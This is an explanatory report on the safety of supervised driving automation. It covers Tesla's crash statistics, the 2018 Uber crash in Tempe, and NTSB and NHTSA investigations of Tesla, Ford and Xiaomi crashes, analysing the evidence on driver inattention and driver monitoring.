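Tesla has published crash figures for its own cars since 2018, and they look far better. Its older reports gave the average miles between crashes with Autopilot on. EVMagz reports an average of 6.36 million miles for the third quarter of 2025, down from about 7 million a year earlier, and notes that the figures tend to vary by season.

The main flaw in these reports was that they did not account for people using Autopilot mostly on motorways. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes. A driver with no automation who stayed on interstates would therefore have about 38% as many crashes per mile as the average for all roads. Cicchino reports that the gap between driving with and without Autopilot shrank when Noah Goodall, a civil engineer, adjusted Tesla's figures for motorway driving.

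Tesla's newer figures cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. In February 2026, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. In July, Alvarez (2026) reported in *Europe* Tesla's claim that FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving, based on 65 million kilometres in five European countries.

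According to EVwire, the latest version combines data from about 70,000 European customers between 10 April and 24 August 2026, from 1.9 billion miles of North American driving in 2025, and from 1.6 million kilometres driven by Tesla's engineers in Europe.

Chance is not a serious problem in North America, where 830 collisions give a margin of error of about 7%. It could be one in Europe, where 65 million kilometres would produce only about eight major collisions at the North American rate. That is too few for a precise ratio, though Tesla may also be counting less serious collisions. The European customers had also used the system for less than five months, and cameras have recorded drivers becoming less attentive within weeks. The more important question is whether Tesla is comparing like with like.

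Tesla now separates motorways from other roads, which is an improvement. Federal statistics do not provide a matching breakdown for the average American driver, so Tesla took the breakdown from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the national average. The "US average" for motorways therefore relies partly on Tesla's own data, and it would be wrong if other people's crashes were split differently between road types.

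The national average includes old cars without emergency braking, so a new Tesla would probably crash less often than average even with no automation. Tesla also compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, which removes most of this difference in car age. The company rightly calls this the more direct comparison.

Tesla's national average for major collisions counts vehicles in crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Tesla chose this measure as the closest match to its own category, which it associates with the deployment of airbags and other restraints. But a car can need towing even if no airbag deployed, which would make the national rate look worse by comparison. Crashes not reported to the police have the opposite effect. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids both problems if the company classifies their crashes in the same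 way.

**Drivers and conditions.** Comparing Teslas with other Teslas does not solve this problem, because owners decide when to use FSD and may drive themselves in snow, in roadworks or whenever the car seems to be struggling. Suppose that 20% of miles are difficult and have five times the crash rate of easy ones, and that drivers use automation for half of the easy miles and none of the difficult ones. Even if automation had no effect on safety, manual driving would have 2.3 times as many crashes per mile as automated driving. People who choose FSD may also differ from those who do not.

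This kind of selection would have to be stronger than in the example to explain a fivefold gap on its own. Tesla's figures are therefore consistent with a real benefit, but they do not establish one or show how large it is. They also do not show whether the car would be safe without its driver, because they do not include how often a driver took over in time.

Tesla's safety claims have drawn political and technical scepticism. Senator Markey's office published a letter in 2026 questioning whether the company had rigorous data for broad statements such as "85% less crashes". Goodall told The Verge Today that FSD seemed on the surface to be performing fairly well, but that he had little faith in the numbers because of what he called Tesla's past deceptions. Such distrust doesn't show that the figures are wrong, but outsiders would need mileage and crash data broken down by road, weather and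 driver to check them.

### The case for a net benefit or harm

Tesla claims a net benefit in its 2026 figures, but they do not come from a controlled test. Cicchino found no convincing evidence of a benefit in the Nissan and BMW data, though those data cannot rule one out. The behavioural studies give good reason to fear harm, since drivers who look away for longer should correct fewer of the system's errors. However, none of these studies measured a rise in crashes, and steadier following distances or fewer lapses in lane-keeping could offset some of the errors that drivers miss.

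Federal crash reports alone cannot provide a crash rate, because they count crashes without the matching mileage. The NTSB concluded in March 2026 that the reports are probably incomplete, partly because carmakers differ in how they learn of crashes.

Cicchino recommends studies that use data from the cars themselves to record when and where drivers have the automation on. These studies would still have to account for drivers who switch it off when the road gets difficult. One solution would be to make the system available to the same owners only in randomly chosen weeks, then compare all their crashes in those weeks with all their crashes in the other weeks, whether or not the automation was on at the time. This would take a very large fleet, because crashes are rare and only some miles would be automated. A carmaker that can change its cars' software remotely is better placed to run such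 a trial than any university.

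## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on Sunday 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car was driving itself around an 11.2-mile test route while Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, supervised it from the driver's seat. Crash statistics rarely show what a driver was doing in the final seconds, but here investigators had the car's sensor records, video of Vasquez and data from her phone.

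The fullest public accounts are the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and its *Vehicle Automation Report*, which focuses on the software and sensors.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres ahead and had already begun to cross. The software tracked her from then until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

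| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Continuing along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and continuing along the left lane |
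| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Continuing along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez steers, which switches off the automation |

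Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Before the impact, the car had slowed by about 6 mph, mainly because its route turned right at the next junction.

The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from a typical goal for that kind of object. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, none with a history of moving sideways. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Under either assumption, it did not predict that she would be in the car's path until she was almost in it.

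Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. But the company trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

For Vasquez, this was a silent failure until an alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had given her a clear alert that its automation was switching off, and she had taken control three seconds later.

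### Why the car did not brake

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. It then followed these steps:

1. It suppressed any planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this second but received no alert.
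2. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could prevent a collision, the car braked up to those limits.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the operator receiving an alert while braking was suppressed, but the NTSB timeline puts the alert at the end of that period. Uber said it suppressed braking because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. That was a fair concern, since a car that stops suddenly on a clear road may be hit from behind.

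Removing the one-second delay, which has attracted much of the attention, would have achieved little on its own. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, judging by the recorded speeds. Braking immediately at the full 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2. It would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Under the third step, the car would not have tried to brake hard anyway, because it could not avoid the collision.

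The XC90 also came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. These worked when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two companies' systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. It also specified the system's pedestrian braking only for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the speed of Uber's car. But the NTSB cites a closed-course test by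 Thatcham Research, a British organisation, which used the speed of Uber's car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber relied on one operator to compensate for each of these weaknesses. She was supposed to see the pedestrian if the software mispredicted a path, brake if the software suppressed braking, and replace the Volvo system that Uber had switched off. The NTSB describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. These safeguards therefore failed together when she looked away.

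Uber resumed road tests nine months later with the Volvo systems on. It had also removed the braking delay and changed the software to brake hard to soften a crash and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph.

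These changes show that better safeguards were feasible. They support the suspicion that Uber accepted weaker ones because an operator was present, but without an operator it might not have tested on public roads.

### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg. She had just entered the lane to the car's left. The NTSB considered this the point at which an attentive driver would normally have been looking towards her, since drivers in a curve seldom look outside their own lane.

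Police determined that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. From the recorded 44.8 mph, it would have stopped in about 22 metres. That left the driver 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to notice Herzberg, decide to brake and press the pedal.

| Time from leaving the curve to full braking | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | Stops 22 metres short |
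| 2.0 seconds | Stops 12 metres short |
| 2.5 seconds | Stops 2 metres short |
| 3.0 seconds | Hits her at about 27 mph if she is still in the way |

A common assumption is that an alert driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, so the car could have stopped with plenty of room. The NTSB allowed slightly less time to react, 1.9 seconds, apparently by subtracting the stopping time from the time left before impact. This is cautious, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Counting from the first radar detection, it estimated that an attentive operator would have had up to about four seconds to respond. It concluded that such an operator could likely have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

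It is less certain whether a driver would have noticed Herzberg as soon as she came into view. She appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, and the police chief concluded from the video that the crash was difficult to avoid (Dawid, *Tempe Police Chief*, 2018). But investigators who visited at the same time of night found the road much brighter than it looks in the recording. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. *Uber driver streaming Hulu prior to deadly self-driving crash in Tempe* (2018) later quoted the police report, which called the crash "entirely avoidable".

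The police test probably overstates how well an ordinary driver would have done, because the officer was travelling at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. Green, who has worked as an expert witness, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that many or most normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg, citing her dark clothing, the low light and how unexpected it was for someone to walk into the car's path. He adds that supervising a reliable machine would have slowed an operator's response further.

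These are good reasons to doubt that every attentive operator would have stopped, but they do not justify Green's stronger claim that Vasquez's looking away had no effect on the outcome. In the Volvo test-track experiment, with cars travelling at a similar speed, 72% of supervisors avoided an obstacle that appeared about three seconds ahead, though the obstacle was directly in front of them. Even a late response could have helped Herzberg by reducing the impact speed or giving her time to get clear.

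### Where the operator was looking

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. For 34% of that time, Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. If a dangerous error had come at a random moment, there would have been about a one in three chance that she was looking down.

The safety driver's longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds. She looked down for the last time about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before it.

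The NTSB reports that Vasquez's account with a video service streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm. She told its investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. According to Green, she said she had been using the messaging app Slack for work. The streaming record makes the television show the most likely explanation for so many glances at the same place, but it does not prove what she was looking at in any given second, because the camera could not see the phone.

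### How Uber checked its operators

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave the operator in the driver's seat a tablet that made recording simpler and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Green says in *Death By Uber 3* that some employees had warned against the change.

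The NTSB concluded that using one operator instead of two increased the remaining operator's workload and removed a safeguard. A second operator might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder for Vasquez to watch television. Vasquez had begun her training as the second operator and switched to working alone in October 2017.

Uber prohibited operators from using phones and could dismiss them for it. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber kept no record of how often they checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and it retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

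Uber knew about the phone use before the crash, but those 18 cases can't establish how common it was because Uber was not checking a representative sample. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, whom Uber had rewarded for her overall performance in late 2017. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and installed cameras that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

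The fleet's earlier record gave little warning of a fatal crash. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, including 25 rear-end crashes. Pedestrians vandalised stationary test cars in two others. The remaining two bear more directly on supervision:

- A test car hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, and the operator did not prevent the crash.
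- An operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The intervention caused a collision but may have prevented a worse one.

### The probable cause and who was to blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It found that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan.

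Two other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice. From 1 March 2018, Arizona required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could bring themselves to a safe condition. Uber did not have to do this because its cars carried operators. The state and the company therefore both accepted Vasquez's presence as enough, and neither checked that she was watching the road.

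Green objects that the NTSB blamed Vasquez for a failure that its own analysis showed was predictable. The agency had found that people are very poor at monitoring automation and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 72 times without a crash like this one. Green suspects that investigators tend to blame the human action closest in time to the crash, and he would put more weight on who had the time, knowledge and resources to prevent it. By that test, he considers Uber and Herzberg the major causes.

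The main reply is that Vasquez did more than lose concentration. Her phone was streaming a show about three minutes before the car entered a public road, so fatigue from watching the road on that trip cannot explain why it was on. In vigilance experiments, people try to watch and still miss things. Dozens of uneventful laps may explain why she felt safe looking away, but she was also breaking a rule that Uber had taught her.

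Vasquez's responsibility does not reduce Uber's. The company had reason to expect that some operators would use their phones, because it had already caught 18 doing so. A more conscientious operator might have prevented this crash, but Uber seldom checked how its operators behaved. In a separate statement, the NTSB vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also accused Uber of "complacency" for removing the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

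Green is right that the probable-cause statement does not mention the software's failure, although the NTSB criticised both the software's predictions and its braking rules in its findings. The NTSB does not formally assign blame, but when it names one person's failure as the cause, many readers will conclude that she was to blame.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the original charge carried a minimum of one year in prison. Under the plea agreement, her conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

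Green writes in *Death By Uber 1* that Uber "escaped all liability", while Vasquez was prosecuted. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether an attentive operator would have avoided hitting Herzberg.

### What one crash can and cannot show

The Tempe records show in unusual detail how supervision can fail. The software made an error and gave no warning, the operator was looking elsewhere, and Uber had switched off a system that might have braked the car. Each of these failures suggests a remedy that engineers can test.

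The crash does not show how often supervision fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if each trip covered the whole loop. One death in that distance is about 160 times the US average per mile, but this comparison is biased because it selects the route where somebody died and leaves out Uber's testing elsewhere. Even without that bias, one death would be compatible with an expected number of deaths anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 over the same distance.

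The NTSB report also gives no count of successful rescues. Uber had a starting point for one, because it asked operators who took control to mark on a tablet whether the situation had been critical. Without a count, the error Vasquez missed could be one of ten dangerous errors by Uber's cars or one of thousands.

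## Investigations of crashes under Level 2 driving systems

People who buy a Level 2 car do much the same job as Uber's operator in Tempe, but without training or an employer to check on them. Two US agencies investigate their crashes. The NTSB determines the probable cause and makes non-binding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order a recall if it finds a defect.

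### Three fatal crashes under Autopilot

The NTSB first investigated a death under partial automation after a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida. Two later Tesla cases had much in common with it.

| Crash | What the car got wrong | What is known about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Did not respond to a lorry crossing the road ahead | In 37 minutes of Autopilot use, the car had detected hands on the wheel for about 25 seconds |
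| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Steered out of its lane towards a concrete barrier and sped up | Was playing a game on his phone |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Did not respond to a lorry crossing the road ahead | Had switched Autopilot on about 10 seconds earlier; the car then detected no hands on the wheel for most of that time |

Neither the car nor the driver braked in any of the three crashes. In both Florida cases, the NTSB included the lorry driver's failure to give way in the probable cause. The NTSB reports that the probable cause in all of its earlier Level 2 investigations included the Tesla driver's inattention or distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation.

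The evidence for that finding is stronger in some cases than in others. In Mountain View, investigators knew about the game. In other cases, they inferred that the driver had disengaged because he did nothing about an obvious hazard that an attentive person would have had time to avoid. That inference is reasonable, but some drivers in the Volvo test-track experiment hit an obstacle while looking straight at it because they expected the car to brake. A driver who did nothing about a lorry may likewise have seen it and waited for the car to act.

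The Delray Beach crash is also hard to attribute to the tedium of monitoring, because the automation had been on for only about ten seconds. The driver may have learned to trust the system on earlier trips.

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB repeated a recommendation that six carmakers develop a better way to judge whether drivers were engaged. All six had relied on steering torque alone. By 2026 the NTSB rated the responses of five of them as acceptable.

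### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA's largest inquiry into Autopilot, EA22-002, grew out of an earlier one into Teslas that had driven into emergency vehicles or the scenes around them. NHTSA examined whether the system did enough to keep drivers supervising. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use during or shortly before the crash.

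| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off the steering without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
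| An early version of Full Self-Driving was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three groups and set aside the other 489. About half of the crashes initially linked to Autopilot were therefore irrelevant or impossible to assess.

The evidence was also less detailed for later crashes. Investigators studied onboard video, crash recorders and data logs in detail for the 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the 510 after that, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video or logs for only some.

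The detailed set included 143 crashes in which the front of the car hit something. In 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

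In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had a view of the hazard for at least five seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds and needs about 70 metres to stop under hard braking, so a driver with a five-second view could have waited more than two and a half seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

Most drivers reacted very late or not at all. In 135 crashes with usable records, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered that late. In one March 2023 crash, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged from public information that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child.

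These figures show that supervision failed in the crashes, but not how often it fails, because the sample excludes drivers who saw the hazard and braked in time. NHTSA's analysis also has no matching group of manual crashes. Drivers without automation also hit things they should have seen, and a sample of ordinary rear-end crashes might include many drivers who braked late.

### A handover nobody noticed

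In the 111 crashes in the third group, drivers had switched off Autopilot's steering without realising it. Autopilot combines a cruise control, which manages speed and distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Turning the wheel firmly enough switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on. Drivers thought the car was still steering, so nobody steered for a few seconds and the car left its lane at speed.

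In the detailed set, 43 of the 55 crashes of this kind happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. Unlike participants in takeover experiments, these drivers had already taken control without knowing it, so they had no reason to hurry.

NHTSA blamed the crashes on a combination of disengaged drivers and Autopilot's design. In its tests, comparable systems from other carmakers let the driver steer, pausing lane centring and then resuming it, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off. NHTSA reasoned that this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, even though the car depended on them to correct it.

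### The finding against Autopilot

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the inquiry, concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". Autopilot was easy to switch on, worked in many places and appeared to handle the car well, but it did little to check whether the driver was paying attention. NHTSA called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the car and what it could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

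NHTSA's best evidence of a design fault is that drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for driver engagement. Drivers could evidently meet those criteria without supervising the car, which fits what researchers saw when they filmed new Tesla owners learning to respond to attention reminders. The comparison with other carmakers adds some support, since NHTSA found Tesla to be an outlier in combining such weak checks with such a permissive system. The agency did not base its conclusion on a crash rate.

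The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers use words such as "assist" or "team". The criticism is plausible, but the crash data cannot separate the effect of the name from that of everything else about the car.

### The recall and its uncertain effect

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023, after two months of discussions with NHTSA. It covered 2,031,220 cars, every model that Tesla had built with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

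- An optional setting lets the driver start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting on, overriding the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
- The car demands more attention when it approaches traffic lights or other controls away from motorways.
- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot comes on.
- A driver who ignores enough warnings loses the use of Autopilot for a week.
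- On the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings appear in larger type and higher on the central screen.

The first change addresses the crashes in which nobody was steering. But on cars that customers already owned, the setting was off by default, and owners had to turn it on in a menu. They could also turn it off again, even while driving.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24-009, on the day it closed the old one in April 2024. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update: nine cars hit something ahead, six crashed after losing grip and five crashed after an accidental override. Its engineers tested a car with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Tesla had also released other updates, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, without making them part of the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*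 (2024) says the new inquiry would consider why they were left out.

The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they don't reliably show whether it helped. In the year or so to August 2023, there were 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 17 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall would be a large drop. However, NHTSA called this count preliminary, many cars received the update partway through the period, and some crashes are reported late. A fair comparison needs the miles driven on Autopilot with the update and without it, which NHTSA requested from Tesla in May 2024.

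By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate is high for a recall, but it doesn't show how many owners use the optional setting or whether they now pay more attention. It is unclear whether NHTSA has closed the query.

### Inquiries into Full Self-Driving

These findings do not extend to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). NHTSA set aside crashes involving that system in EA22-002, and its May 2024 letter excluded the system from the definition of the product under review.

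NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or other conditions of poor visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency opened another inquiry in October 2025, after dozens of reports that cars using the system had broken traffic laws, for instance by driving through red lights or into the wrong lane.

The second inquiry is directly relevant to supervision because NHTSA set out to examine whether drivers had any warning and enough time to respond. If a car stops properly at a red light and then moves off while the light is still red, an attentive driver has perhaps a second to notice the mistake. Opening an inquiry does not establish a defect, and neither set of reports yields an error rate.

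### San Antonio: a distracted driver logged as attentive

In March 2026, the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which monitors the driver with a camera. The camera did not prevent the crashes, although it should avoid the main weakness of monitoring drivers through steering torque.

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 75 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times Texas's legal limit for driving, which may be why he had stopped there.

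The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was visible from about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds, away. A car at that speed needs about 260 feet to stop under hard braking, so the Ford's driver could have waited more than nine seconds after the Honda came into view before braking and still stopped in time. At night it takes time to recognise that a car ahead is stationary, and drivers don't expect one on a quiet motorway. Still, the driver of a Chevrolet a few seconds ahead of the Ford had noticed the Honda and changed lanes.

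The automation was unlikely to help, which left the driver as the only safeguard likely to work. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Like Uber, Ford wanted to avoid braking for false alarms, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. The separate emergency braking system could in principle act at any speed, but only if it identified a hazard with high confidence, which Ford said it would not expect in these conditions.

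He was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Direction of gaze, in order | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

He looked at the road for one second in total and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (Another passage in the NTSB's report gives 0.4 seconds as the total, but the intervals above add up to the full five seconds.) During this time the system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

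It did so because of how Ford had defined distraction. A timer started when the driver looked away from the road, and the car issued an alert if the timer reached five seconds. Any look at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. His longest look at the screen was 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to five seconds. In theory, a driver who glanced up for 0.2 seconds just before each five-second limit could spend 96% of a journey looking at the screen without an alert.

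The system had alerted the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five continuous seconds. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP uses a stricter test for its top ratings. Monitoring systems must detect a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit unless he had looked at the road for two seconds in between. But he went back to the screen after two alerts, so a third might not have stopped him.

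The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's distraction, which it traced to overreliance on BlueCruise. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. The agency could not interview him, and it inferred overreliance from his familiarity with the system and the way he divided his attention. But drivers also get absorbed in navigation screens in cars with no automation.

Better automatic braking might have helped the Honda's driver more than better monitoring would have. From September 2029, a federal rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to begin braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. One study the NTSB cites puts the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash at about 76%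 at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed and a phone

Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars on a motorway in Philadelphia at 72 mph. Both of their drivers died. According to the police, one car had broken down and the driver of the other had stopped to help.

This crash is weaker evidence about automation because the Ford's driver would have been dangerous in any car. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and tests also found cannabis. She was driving after three in the morning, at 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone.

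The car's speed alone took away most of the driver's time to respond. The road gave a clear view of about 160 metres. At 71 mph, hard braking would take about 72 metres, leaving her 2.8 seconds to start braking. At the 45 mph limit, she would have had about 6.5 seconds. A car ahead also swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them for part of the approach.

The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But its photograph from two seconds before impact shows a dark object in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position with a phone. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking at the road, because the camera sat below the phone and could not detect that it blocked his view.

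The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. Her phone records show no call or message in progress at the time, but they would not show the use of other apps, and investigators never had access to the phone. She had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. The NTSB suspected that she may have moved the phone up to avoid another.

BlueCruise made some of this easier because it worked hands-free at up to 80 mph and did not adjust for the work zone unless the driver had switched on a speed-limiting feature. That feature could allow up to 20 mph over the limit, and the car's map still showed the old limit of 55 mph. The NTSB listed Ford's poor integration of speed control as a contributing factor, after the driver's impairment, distraction and speeding. It also concluded that if the car had been traveling at 45 mph, its collision-avoidance systems would have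 been more likely to warn her sooner or soften the impact.

### Xiaomi: a warning with seconds to spare

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui, China, killing the three young women in it. The car had been using Xiaomi's Level 2 motorway system as it approached roadworks that closed part of the road. Unlike the Ford drivers, this driver received a warning about the obstacle and took over.

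Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data on 1 April:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver switches the system on at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car issues an alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering and pressing the brake about a third of the way |
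| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last confirmed speed before this was 97 km/h |

The driver took over within about a second, well under the average of 2.72 seconds in experiments, but the car crashed one to three seconds later. Judging safety by the number of takeovers would count this case as a success despite the crash.

A car travelling at 116 km/h needs about 74 metres to stop under hard braking, plus 32 metres for every second before the driver brakes. No driver could have stopped the car in time if it hit the barrier two seconds after the warning, but with four seconds' warning, a driver who braked hard within a second might just have managed.

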